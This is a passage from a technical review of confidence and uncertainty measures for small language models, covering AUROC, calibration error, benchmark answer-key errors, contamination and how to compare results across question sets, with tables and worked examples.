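| Ministral 3 3B | 37%, 0.618 | 34%, 0.719 | 19%, 0.736 |

Accuracy mostly falls as models get smaller, but AUROC shows no clear trend with size. Ministral 3 3B has a higher AUROC than GPT-4.1 on MMLU and MedMCQA, although it gets far fewer answers right. On TruthfulQA, it has the lowest AUROC of the five models.

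Taking the best of nine scores slightly inflates every model's result, but the pattern does not depend on it. With p(True) alone, Ministral 3 3B still beats GPT-4.1 on MMLU (0.669 against 0.622) and narrowly on MedMCQA (0.652 against 0.639). The p(True) scores for gpt-oss-120b are at chance on all three sets, which is harder to interpret. It may be that a model trained to reason before answering gives uninformative probabilities when it has to reply immediately with a letter.

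Adding a "none of the above" option helped here too. Kapikiran and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Ministral 3 3B choose among their own four answers and this option, and treated the option's probability as a sign of doubt. This raised AUROC in 11 of 12 comparisons. With the simplest method of this kind, AUROC for Ministral 3 3B on MMLU rose from 0.545 to 0.676.

Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that smaller models are "just as reliable" as much larger ones. This is too strong, because AUROC doesn't measure how many errors a model makes. Suppose each model's confidence threshold is set to accept half of its right answers, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The accuracy and AUROC figures for MMLU then give roughly these results per 1,000 questions.

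| Model | AUROC | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.719 | 171 | 136 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.622 | 279 | 146 | 34% |
| GPT-4.1, if its AUROC were 0.719 | 0.719 | 279 | 91 | 25% |

At equal AUROC, the small model's accepted answers contain many more errors than GPT-4.1's. GPT-4.1 gives the user more right answers and a lower share of wrong ones even at its actual AUROC, which is lower than the small model's.

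A weaker model's errors may also be easier to detect. Suppose a strong model gets 80 of 100 questions right and makes 20 plausible mistakes, while a weak model makes the same 20 mistakes plus 40 obvious ones. For both models, the uncertainty method ranks a right answer above a plausible mistake 60% of the time and above an obvious mistake every time. The strong model's AUROC is 0.60, and the weak model's is (20 × 0.60 + 40 × 1.00)/60, or about 0.87. The weak model's AUROC is higher only because of its obvious mistakes, since plausible mistakes are equally hard to detect in both models.

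The MMLU questions in this test are also unusual because Kapikiran and colleagues' prompt omits the answer options, and another model checks the reply against the reference answer. Without the options, a question such as "Which of the following is true?" has no definite answer. This helps explain why Gemma 4 E4B got only about 40% right, far below its reported score on the harder MMLU-Pro, which lists the options. A strong model may often give a reasonable answer that differs from the reference. The grader would mark that answer wrong even though the model's confidence was justified, which would lower its AUROC.

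### Are small models more overconfident?

Small models usually look much more overconfident than large ones when measured by ECE. The table gives Wang and Zhang's results for confidence stated in a single reply. The last column in each group is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. Otherwise, average confidence is lower than the sum.

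| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | Sum | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | .48 | .480 | .96 | .26 | .643 | .91 |
| Qwen3 30B | .72 | .248 | .97 | .35 | .582 | .93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | .89 | .067 | .96 | .56 | .318 | .88 |
| GPT-5-mini | .89 | .051 | .94 | .62 | .118 | .74 |

On TriviaQA, all four models probably stated an average confidence of about 95%. The larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were right more often. Wang and Zhang caution that better calibration in stronger models may largely reflect their accuracy. Chhikara's free-form SimpleQA results fit this explanation, since GPT-4o was far more accurate than Llama 3 8B but had a similar implied confidence (about .80 for GPT-4o).

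On HotpotQA, which has harder questions, GPT-5-mini lowered its confidence to about 0.74 at most, while Qwen3 4B seems to have stayed near 0.91. So small models can be worse at adjusting their overall confidence to difficult material, even when they rank individual answers fairly well. AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.737 for Qwen3 4B and 0.787 for GPT-5-mini, a much smaller gap than in ECE. A developer can correct constant overconfidence with a few hundred graded answers, but not a poor ranking.

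Ou and colleagues report that larger models give lower uncertainty scores under every method they tested, and suggest a scaling law. They tested only two sizes from each open model family, which is little evidence for a law. Lower uncertainty is also an improvement only if accuracy rises with it. Ranking quality did not improve consistently with size. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of p(True) rose from 0.650 to 0.858 between Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, but fell from 0.523 to 0.487 between Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. Among models this small, the family can matter more than the size.

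## Are the questions still fit for testing today's small models?

AUROC compares a model's confidence scores on right and wrong answers, so a question set can test a confidence score only if the model gets a fair number of questions wrong. All 14 sets in Chuang and colleagues' comparison date from 2021 or earlier. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter model failed about four in five GSM8K problems. Small models have since improved greatly, but more on some kinds of question than others.

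### What small models score now

Developers have stopped reporting scores on several of these sets. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on the models of that name, doesn't include GSM8K, CommonsenseQA or BoolQ among its benchmarks. Google DeepMind also leaves all three out of its Gemma 4 results, and uses the harder MMLU-Pro instead of the original MMLU.

The table gives recent scores on two successors to MMLU. MMLU-Redux is a corrected sample of MMLU, and MMLU-Pro has harder questions with up to ten options. The scores come from *Ministral 3*, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) and the model cards *Qwen3.5 4B* and *Qwen3.5 9B*.

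| Model | MMLU-Redux | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B (base) | 73.5% | – |
| Ministral 3 8B (base) | 79.3% | – |
| Gemma 4 E2B | – | 60.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | – | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 88.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.1% | 82.5% |

The rows aren't a fair comparison of the models, because the Ministral figures are for base models shown five examples, while the Gemma models are instruction-tuned and reason before they answer.

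In mathematics, developers have moved on to competition problems. On MATH, a set of such problems, the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models score 83.0% (3B) and 87.6% (8B). GSM8K is much easier, so both would probably score above 90% on it. However, in early 2025, Srivastava and colleagues measured 70.7% on GSM8K for the base version of Qwen2.5 3B. A more lenient program for finding the final number raised this to 76.2%, so about 72 of the model's 386 apparent mistakes came from the format of its answers.

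Questions that depend on memory remain difficult for small models. Ministral 3 3B answers 59.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly and the 8B version 68.1%, compared with 79.3% for the 24B model they derive from. A small model has less room to store facts, however well it reasons. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes an extreme case, a 10.2B model called Logos. After further training, it solved 67.5% of the problems in AIME 2025, a difficult school competition, but its base version scored only 54.0% on MMLU.

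The old question sets can still be too hard for the smallest models. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on models with 0.6 billion parameters, describes most existing benchmarks as overly challenging at that size, though it still uses GSM8K, MMLU, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. A set that is nearly useless for testing confidence in a 9-billion-parameter model can therefore still suit a model a tenth of that size.

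### Few mistakes, and many of them false

When a model answers nearly every question correctly, the small number of wrong answers makes AUROC estimates less precise. A model that gets 95% of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions right leaves about 66 wrong answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.85, the 95% margin of error on that AUROC is about ±0.05, compared with about ±0.02 at 70% accuracy. At 95% accuracy, the margin is about ±0.10 on SVAMP, with 15 wrong answers, and about ±0.13 on MultiArith, with nine.

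The newer mathematics sets are often too small to solve this problem. AIME has 30 questions a year. Gemma 4 E2B gets 37.5% of the 2026 problems right, which is a good level of difficulty for testing confidence, but 11 right answers and 19 wrong ones give a margin of error of about 0.14.

High accuracy also makes errors in the answer key more harmful. Suppose a model gives 950 right and 50 wrong answers, the true AUROC is 0.85, and errors in the key reverse 2% of the marks at random. On average, 19 right answers are then marked wrong, and one wrong answer is marked right. Of the 68 answers now marked wrong, 28% are actually right, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.75.

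The short formula for equal numbers of right and wrong answers, $A(1-2p)+p$, would give 0.84. In the next table, the true AUROC stays at 0.85 and the share of reversed marks stays at 2%, while only the model's accuracy changes.

| True accuracy | Apparent mistakes that are really right answers | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 0.84 |
| 70% | 5% | 0.83 |
| 90% | 16% | 0.79 |
| 95% | 28% | 0.75 |
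| 98% | 50% | 0.67 |

If a researcher tested the same method on a series of increasingly accurate models, its AUROC could fall from 0.83 to 0.67 even though the method had not changed. The researcher might wrongly conclude that strong models are worse at recognising their mistakes. At 95% accuracy, the random errors also shrink one method's true lead of 0.10 over another to about 0.07, and the shortage of wrong answers makes any lead harder to detect.

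Real errors in answer keys are not random. If the key is wrong, a good model may give the true answer with high confidence, and the test then penalises the confidence score even though the answer was right. Unclear questions can have the opposite effect. If a question has two readings and the key accepts only one, a model may answer the other with low confidence, and the confidence score then gets credit for detecting a mistake when the fault lies in the question.

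### What audits of the answer keys found

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects, to create MMLU-Redux. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, they estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Some have the wrong answer in the key, some have several right options or none, and others are too unclear to answer. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had a problem.

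At this rate, flawed questions matter much more for the best small models than for weaker ones. A model that gets 91% of the sound questions right, roughly the level of Qwen3.5 9B, makes real mistakes on about 8.4% of the full set. If it is also marked wrong on every flawed question, those account for 44% of its apparent mistakes. For a model that gets 60% of the sound questions right, the share is 15%. Both shares are upper limits, because a model's answer to a flawed question will sometimes match the answer key.

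The Ministral 3 base models score about 3 points higher on MMLU-Redux than on the original MMLU (73.5% against 70.7%, and 79.3% against 76.1%). Better answer keys probably explain part of this. But MMLU-Redux also weights every subject equally, while the original has far more questions on some subjects than on others, so the difference does not measure the effect of MMLU's errors alone.

Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned the GSM8K test set to produce GSM8K-Platinum. They ran strong models on all 1,319 questions and checked by hand the 219 that at least one model got wrong. They removed 110 questions as unclear or otherwise faulty and corrected the answers to ten more, so about 9% of the set had a problem. On the original questions, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each appeared to make 45 mistakes. On the cleaned set, Llama made 17 and Claude made two.

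The same correction to an answer key matters less for weaker models. Raising a model's accuracy from 60% to 62% would remove only a twentieth of its apparent mistakes, while raising it from 95% to 97% would remove two-fifths.

HellaSwag appears to be in worse condition. The data company Surge AI (2022) checked a sample and found errors in 36% of the items, counting ungrammatical or senseless text as well as wrong answer keys. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) replaced the beginning of each description with meaningless filler text, and more than 65% of the models' choices stayed the same. For those items, a model's confidence probably reflects how natural an ending sounds more than how well it fits the situation. HellaSwag supplies more than a quarter of the questions in Chuang and colleagues' comparison, so pooling questions across the sets gives its items a lot of weight.

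### Questions the model may have seen before

Public test questions also end up in training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set, GSM1k, to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and several model families showed signs of overfitting at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger gaps between the two scores, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K.

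*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns 100 GSM8K questions into templates and fills in new names and numbers. Accuracy generally fell when only the numbers changed, and adding an irrelevant remark to a problem lowered it by up to 65%. Memorisation may not fully explain the first drop, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. The second drop resembles what Patel and colleagues found with SVAMP.

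Developers try to keep test questions out of the training data. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions filtering for this purpose, and Vollmer removed text that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question. Such a filter catches copies but can miss a paraphrase, a translation or the same problem with different numbers.

There is little direct evidence of how memorisation affects confidence scores, because the comparisons of uncertainty methods described so far don't separate memorised questions from new ones. But memorisation would probably make a confidence score look better at telling right answers from wrong ones than it is on new questions. Suppose a model has memorised 30 of 100 questions and answers them correctly, with more confidence than it has in any of its mistakes. It gets 49 of the other 70 right, and its AUROC on those 70 is 0.70. Its AUROC over all 100 questions is then (30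 + 49 × 0.70)/79, or 0.81, but on new questions it would be 0.70.

Memorisation may not help all the methods equally. A model that has memorised a solution gives its text a high probability and repeats it in nearly every sample, which directly helps token probability and consistency. The effect on p(True) and stated confidence is harder to predict. A researcher could test this by computing each method's AUROC on GSM8K questions and on versions with new numbers, then checking whether the methods rank differently.

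### Several right answers

Most of the sets assume that each question has one right answer, but many ordinary questions have several. Asked for an over-the-counter headache medicine, a model might name acetaminophen in 6 of 20 samples, ibuprofen in 12 and something wrong in the other 2. The model is right 90% of the time, but an answer of acetaminophen agrees with only 30% of the samples. Free-form TruthfulQA has the same problem. For example, Miami and New Orleans are both correct answers if a question asks for a city rainier than Seattle.

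Token probability has a related weakness when a question has several right answers. If a model divides its probability equally among $N$ right answers, each gets at most $1/N$. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* that Llama 3.1 70B's probabilities for the first token spread out more as the number of right answers grew. This happens when the answers start with different tokens, as with the names of two people who shared a prize.

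*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), an earlier dataset, has 2,042 questions that ask for a complete list, such as all the judges in the first season of a television show. With the probability of each answer's first token as the confidence score, Llama 3 8B's AUROC on general knowledge was 0.817 for single-answer questions and 0.696 for lists. Qwen1.5 7B's AUROC fell from 0.733 to 0.647. The single-answer and list questions covered different items, so difficulty may explain part of the gap. Writing a complete list is also a different task from giving one of several acceptable answers.

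Wang and colleagues' own set, MACE, isolates the effect better. It has 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years, and a wider range of years allows more answers. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy increased from 48.0% to 61.7%, but its consistency over 20 samples fell from .513 to .359. Consistency fell much less for Llama 3.1 8B, from .360 to .304. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small model knows fewer of the right answers, so additional right answers add less variation to its samples.

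They conclude that the problem is worse for larger models, which is true of the level of confidence but much less clear for ranking quality. The table gives AUROC on single-answer questions and on an equal mixture of all four types.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, single | Llama 3.1 8B, mixed | Qwen2.5 7B, single | Qwen2.5 7B, mixed | Llama 3.1 70B, single | Llama 3.1 70B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
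| Consistency | 0.815 | 0.770 | 0.784 | 0.753 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| Perplexity | 0.808 | 0.754 | 0.788 | 0.754 | 0.809 | 0.738 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.785 | 0.731 | 0.756 | 0.721 | 0.789 | 0.725 |
| p(True) | 0.759 | 0.685 | 0.762 | 0.710 | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| Stated confidence, two steps | 0.676 | 0.632 | 0.692 | 0.628 | 0.665 | 0.639 |
| Stated confidence, one step | 0.566 | 0.544 | 0.583 | 0.552 | 0.584 | 0.558 |

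Every method scored somewhat higher on single-answer questions than on the mixture. Between the two, consistency's AUROC fell almost as much on the 8-billion-parameter Llama as on the 70-billion one, and p(True)'s fell more on the smaller model. But the order of the methods barely changed, so a developer who used single-answer questions to choose a method would still have picked consistency or perplexity.

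p(True) may be less prone to the problem, since judging a given answer doesn't require choosing among alternatives. Wang and colleagues find that methods with a second prompt are more stable overall, but Llama 3.1 8B is an exception. As the number of right answers rose from one to six, its average p(True) fell by .074 and its two-step stated confidence by .105, both more than consistency did.

Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of all 20 sampled answers, even when the answers differ. This sum had the highest AUROC on the mixture for both small models, but its lead over the next best method was small (0.778 against 0.770 for Llama 3.1 8B). One reason may be that it counts an answer every time it is sampled. If one answer has a probability of 0.90, about 18 samples give it, and the total is about 16. If two right answers have a probability of 0.45 each, the total is about 8, so confidence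 still halves. Counting each distinct answer once would give 0.90 in both cases.

### One question in three versions

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compares questions that have several right answers with questions that are unclearly worded. The researchers wrote 539 questions in three versions, starting from MAQA. The first version has one right answer, the second asks for any one of several, and the third leaves out something essential, for example by asking about the main language of "that region" without naming it. The only correct response to the third version is to ask for clarification or decline to answer.

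They measure how much a confidence score helps when a system withholds its least certain answers, up to 75% of them. With $S$ as the area under the curve of accuracy against the share withheld, the prediction–rejection ratio is

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{S_{\text{method}}-S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{perfect}}-S_{\text{random}}}.$$

A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random ordering scores 0. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the only small model among the five tested.

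| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | .594 | .585 | .503 |
| Consistency (degree matrix) | .639 | .595 | .550 |
| Semantic entropy | .611 | .640 | .530 |
| CoCoA with sequence probability | .589 | .587 | .506 |
| Stated confidence, two steps | .427 | .201 | .333 |

On average across the five models, every method did worse when a question had several right answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, most of the methods in the table hardly changed, and semantic entropy improved. The value for stated confidence fell by more than half.

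The two largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1, account for most of the average decline. Judging from the averages, sequence probability fell from about .60 to .24 on these two. The test itself may be part of the cause. GPT-4.1 made only 28 mistakes on the single-answer questions and 44 on those with several answers, so its results are noisy. Both models also got fewer questions right when any of several answers was acceptable, which should be easier. The added clues in the single-answer version may have helped them, or the models may have given valid answers that were missing from the list, in which case some of the apparent mistakes would again be right answers.

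Unclear questions lowered the score of every method on Llama 3.1 8B. The model usually answered one reading of the question, so its samples agreed and its probabilities stayed fairly high. It asked for clarification or declined in only 3.5% of cases. However, the prompt called for only a short, one-sentence answer, which discourages clarifying questions. The experiment therefore tests whether confidence falls when a model has to answer an unclear question, but provides little evidence of how often the model would ask for clarification if the prompt allowed it.

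## Can results from different question sets be compared or averaged?

Researchers who test an uncertainty method on many question sets usually want to know where it works best and how well it works overall, which requires comparing or combining results across sets. But the sets differ in format, difficulty and size as well as subject, and any of these differences can change AUROC or ECE.

### Subject and format change together

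The table sorts Chuang and colleagues' 14 question sets by domain label and format.

| Domain label | Free-form | Multiple-choice | True/false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, MultiArith, SVAMP | AQuA | – |
| Commonsense | TruthfulQA | CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, Social IQa, WinoGrande | BoolQ |
| Conversation | CoQA | – | – |
| Problem solving | – | MMLU | – |

Three of the four mathematics sets are free-form, and six of the eight commonsense sets are multiple-choice. A difference between the mathematics and commonsense averages may therefore come from format rather than subject. If a method had an AUROC of 0.85 on every free-form set, 0.75 on every multiple-choice set and 0.70 on BoolQ, it would average about 0.83 for mathematics and 0.76 for commonsense. It would seem to suit mathematics better, although the subject makes no difference.

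Subjects could be compared within a single format, but AQuA is the only multiple-choice mathematics set and TruthfulQA is the only free-form commonsense set. Both are unusual, since AQuA resembles a graduate admission exam and TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions. BoolQ is the only true/false set, so the effects of its format and content can't be separated.

Results can differ widely between question sets even when the format is the same. Phalod tested whether p(True) ranks answers better than the averaged token log-probabilities of the options, using multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. For Qwen2.5 7B, p(True) raised AUROC by 0.331 on ARC-Challenge but only 0.074 on TruthfulQA. For TinyLlama 1.1B, it raised AUROC by 0.041 on ARC-Challenge and lowered it by 0.199 on TruthfulQA. Phalod suggests that models may detect faulty reasoning more easily than fluently worded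 false statements, but cautions that the two sets differ in too many ways to establish this.

Answer length also varies with format and subject. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) groups answers by length across four question sets, two translation sets and a summarisation set. The answers came from Mistral 7B and the slightly larger Stable LM 2 12B. The table gives the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for a random one.

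| Method | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | .71 | .67 | .54 | .26 |
| Perplexity | .71 | .71 | .41 | .26 |
| Consistency (degree matrix, entailment model) | .64 | .74 | .77 | .63 |

Sequence probability does better than consistency on the shortest answers and much worse on the longest. But the shortest answers must be mostly letter choices from MMLU, and the longest mostly mathematical solutions, translations and summaries, so the table can't show whether length itself causes the change.

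In a separate test that used only the models' text, consistency beat stated confidence on CoQA and TriviaQA but did worse on MMLU. MMLU was the only multiple-choice set, so the reversal could come from its format or its exam subjects.

### When confidence stays the same and accuracy changes

Chuang and colleagues report that confidence scores had nearly the same distribution on all 14 question sets, and varied much more with the model and the method. They show this for Phi-3.5-mini with a probe trained on other sets, and for Llama 3.1 8B with perplexity. They consider this useful for routing, because a developer can choose a threshold without data from the new task. It is a problem for calibration, though, because accuracy does change from set to set.

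ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in that difference but not in ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|\;\ge\;\Bigl|\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr)\Bigr|=\bigl|\text{accuracy}-\text{average confidence}\bigr|.$$

If a method has an average confidence of .75 on every set, accuracy alone fixes the lowest possible ECE.

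| Accuracy | Lowest possible ECE | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| .35 | .40 | overconfident |
| .55 | .20 | overconfident |
| .75 | 0 | – |
| .95 | .20 | underconfident |

This method has the same confidence on the first and third sets. It appears well calibrated on the third and badly calibrated on the first only because that confidence happens to match the accuracy on the third.

Confidence isn't always this stable. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 3B stated an average confidence of 68% on TriviaQA and 99% on GSM8K. It answered 50% of the TriviaQA questions and 65% of the GSM8K questions correctly, so its confidence rose by 31 percentage points while its accuracy rose by only 15. Chuang and colleagues' finding may hold for some methods and not for others, and two examples out of 64 combinations of model and method are too few to show how general it is.

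A stable confidence distribution also affects ranking when questions from several sets are mixed, as they would be on a phone. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. One score gives high confidence to half the answers in each set. On the easy set, all 50 high-confidence answers and 40 of the 50 low-confidence answers are right. On the hard set, 30 of the 50 high-confidence answers and none of the low-confidence answers are right. Another score gives high confidence to every answer in the easy set and low confidence to every answer in the hard set.

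| Confidence score | AUROC, easy set | AUROC, hard set | AUROC, sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half high and half low in each set | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| High for easy set, low for hard set | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The first score separates right answers from wrong ones within each set, but it rates confident answers the same whether the question is hard or easy. The second only indicates which set a question comes from, yet it has the higher AUROC when the sets are combined. Researchers should report both the average of the separate AUROC values and the combined AUROC, because the average would not show the first score's weakness and the combined value would not show the second's.

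### Correcting ECE for accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, study how accuracy distorts comparisons of calibration between models on the same questions. Their algebra applies equally to one model on two question sets. Let $a$ be accuracy, and let $m_R$ and $m_W$ be the average confidence of right and wrong answers. If the model is overconfident in every group, then

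$$\mathrm{ECE}=a\,m_R+(1-a)\,m_W-a.$$

If a model's mean confidence is $m_R=.85$ on right answers and $m_W=.65$ on wrong ones in two question sets, its ECE is .25 on a set where its accuracy is 50% and .09 on a set where its accuracy is 70%. ECE is lower on the second set because the model gets more answers right, while its mean confidence on right and wrong answers stays the same.

To correct for this, Yang and colleagues reweight the answers in a set with accuracy $a$ to match a chosen accuracy $t$. Each right answer gets the weight $t/a$ and each wrong one $(1-t)/(1-a)$. To reweight the 70% set to 50% accuracy, right answers get a weight of .71 and wrong ones 1.67, and ECE becomes .25 on both sets. AUROC doesn't need this correction because it compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on the number of each.

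In 40 comparisons of a stronger model with a weaker one, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE. When they compared small and large models of the same family, adjusting for accuracy changed which model was better calibrated in up to 53% of cases, depending on the method and the adjustment. This was much less common when the models' accuracies differed by less than 10 percentage points.

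A serious drawback of the reweighting is that it can penalise a well-calibrated model. If a model gets 70% of the questions right and gives every answer a confidence of .70, its ECE is 0. Reweighting to 50% accuracy raises its ECE to .20. A model that correctly becomes more confident on an easier set would be penalised in the same way. Some of the reversals may therefore come from the reweighting. The adjusted ECE is useful alongside the original but can't replace it.

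Yang and colleagues also use a stricter check that keeps only the questions both models got right or both got wrong. This typically kept 78% of the questions. The check works for comparing two models but not two question sets, because the sets have no questions in common.

### Rescaling each set separately

ECE requires scores between 0 and 1, but the negative log-probability of an answer, $U$, has no upper limit. Hobelsberger and colleagues convert it separately for each question set. They cut off $U$ at $q$, the value that 98% of the answers don't exceed, and then stretch the rest to fill the scale:

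$$C=1-\frac{\min(U,q)-U_{\min}}{q-U_{\min}}.$$

The most probable answer in every set therefore gets a confidence of 1 and the least probable 2% get 0, however easy or hard the set is. Suppose $U$ runs from 0 to 4 on a set with short answers and from 0 to 40 on one with long solutions. An answer with $U=2$ has a probability of .14 in both sets, but its confidence is .50 in the first and .95 in the second. The cutoff keeps a few extreme answers from stretching the scale, but if more than 2% of the answers are long and rambling, $q$ falls among them and the other answers get a higher confidence.

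BoolQ shows how this can affect ECE. Sequence probability had an average confidence of .587 there and an accuracy of .790. The difference of .203 exactly matches the reported ECE, so the method was underconfident throughout. The rescaling may have caused much of this underconfidence. If the probabilities of the chosen "yes" or "no" run from 1 down to .50, an answer with a probability of .75 gets a confidence of .58, and one with .50 gets 0, even though a random guess would be right half the time.

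Vashurin and colleagues instead fit the conversion on separate questions with known answers. Their preferred version uses a decreasing curve to map each uncertainty value to the average quality of answers with similar uncertainty. The resulting confidence estimates the share of right answers, and the order of the answers stays the same.

If researchers fit this curve separately for each set, however, almost any method will look well calibrated. Even random scores would give a nearly flat curve at the model's accuracy and an ECE close to 0. Fitting a single curve to all the sets is a harder test, and closer to real use, because questions asked on a phone aren't labeled with the benchmark they resemble.

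### Small sets and chance

AUROC is least precise on small, easy sets. If a model gets 95% of MultiArith's 180 test questions right, there are 171 right answers and only nine wrong ones. A formula by Hanley and McNeil (1982) gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ with $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong answers:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_R-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_W-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_R\,n_W},\qquad Q_1=\frac{A}{2-A},\quad Q_2=\frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

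For an AUROC of 0.80, $Q_1$ is .667, $Q_2$ is .711 and $A^2$ is .64. The sum is then

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{.16+170\times .0267+8\times .0711}{171\times 9}=\frac{5.26}{1539}=.0034,$$

so the standard error is about 0.06. The 95% margin is nearly twice that, and the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91. Ten times as many right answers would only reduce the standard error from 0.058 to 0.055, while doubling the wrong answers to 18 would reduce it to 0.044.

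The formula assumes a particular distribution of scores, and 0.06 is a low estimate. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the standard error is about 0.075. Swapping the right and wrong answers in the formula gives 0.09. On MMLU, a model with 70% accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.004. A difference of 0.05 between two methods would be clear on MMLU but could easily be due to chance on MultiArith.

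Comparing two methods on the same answers removes some of this noise, because an unusually hard sample tends to lower both scores. A paired bootstrap repeatedly draws questions at random with replacement and computes the difference between the two methods' AUROC values on each sample. These differences give an interval for the difference between the methods. Phalod drew 2,000 samples for each combination of model, question set and prompt. The table compares p(True) with averaged option log-probabilities under his default prompt.

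| Model and set | Average difference in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | +0.331 | 0.293 to 0.369 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, ARC-Challenge | +0.041 | −0.015 to 0.095 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | +0.073 | 0.020 to 0.129 |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | +0.018 | −0.038 to 0.071 |

The second and fourth differences could be due to chance. Phalod computed 20 such intervals without correcting for their number, so about one would exclude zero by luck even if the two methods were equally good everywhere.

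Paired intervals cover only chance in the choice of questions, so they don't show how the result would change with another prompt or grader. On SVAMP, where several questions come from the same original problem, they would also be too narrow unless the bootstrap drew whole groups of variants. Results from two question sets can't be paired because the sets contain different questions.

### The same questions in several formats

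The most direct way to separate the effects of format and subject is to use the same questions in each format. For the problem about Natalia's clips, for example, a model could give a number, choose from four options that include 72, or judge whether the total is 144, the result of doubling April's sales instead of halving them. Doing this for several subjects would fill the empty cells in the first table.

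Chhikara used the same SimpleQA questions with and without answer options, and Kim and Kang did this with SciQ and MMLU questions. But adding options also raises accuracy, so differences in ECE between the two versions still need careful interpretation, and lucky guesses lower AUROC. The free-form version needs a grader, whose mistakes can favour some methods. Some questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", can't be asked without options.

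### One format for every task

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, turned five tasks into multiple-choice questions with six options, with 10,000 questions per task. The tasks were exam questions from MMLU, reading comprehension, choosing the next event in HellaSwag, choosing a reply in a dialogue, and choosing a summary of a news article. Two of the six options were always "I don't know" and "None of the above". The dialogue and summary questions originally had two options each, so Ye and colleagues added two more, taken at random from other questions.

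The measure of uncertainty was the size of a prediction set, a list of options that should include the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. The method, conformal prediction, uses $n$ calibration questions with known answers. It gives each question a score of one minus the probability the model assigned to the right option. It then sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. For a new question, each option is scored the same way, and the prediction set contains every option whose score is no higher than the threshold.

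Suppose the accepted error rate is 20% and the right options of nine calibration questions have probabilities of .95, .90, .85, .80, .70, .60, .45, .30 and .10. Each question's score is one minus that probability. The eighth-lowest score is .70, so the set will include every option with a probability of at least .30. If a new question has options with probabilities of .50, .35, .10 and .05, the set contains the first two. If one option has a probability of .92, the set contains only that option, and the smaller set indicates less uncertainty.

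Ye and colleagues averaged the results of this method and a variant that adds up the options' probabilities. The models had 6 to 14 billion parameters and are now outdated. The table shows results for three of them on three tasks.

| Model | MMLU: accuracy, set size | HellaSwag: accuracy, set size | Dialogue: accuracy, set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60%, 2.80 | 63%, 2.48 | 53%, 2.71 |
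| InternLM 7B | 48%, 3.49 | 46%, 3.28 | 44%, 3.63 |
| MPT 7B | 29%, 3.53 | 26%, 3.60 | 24%, 3.59 |

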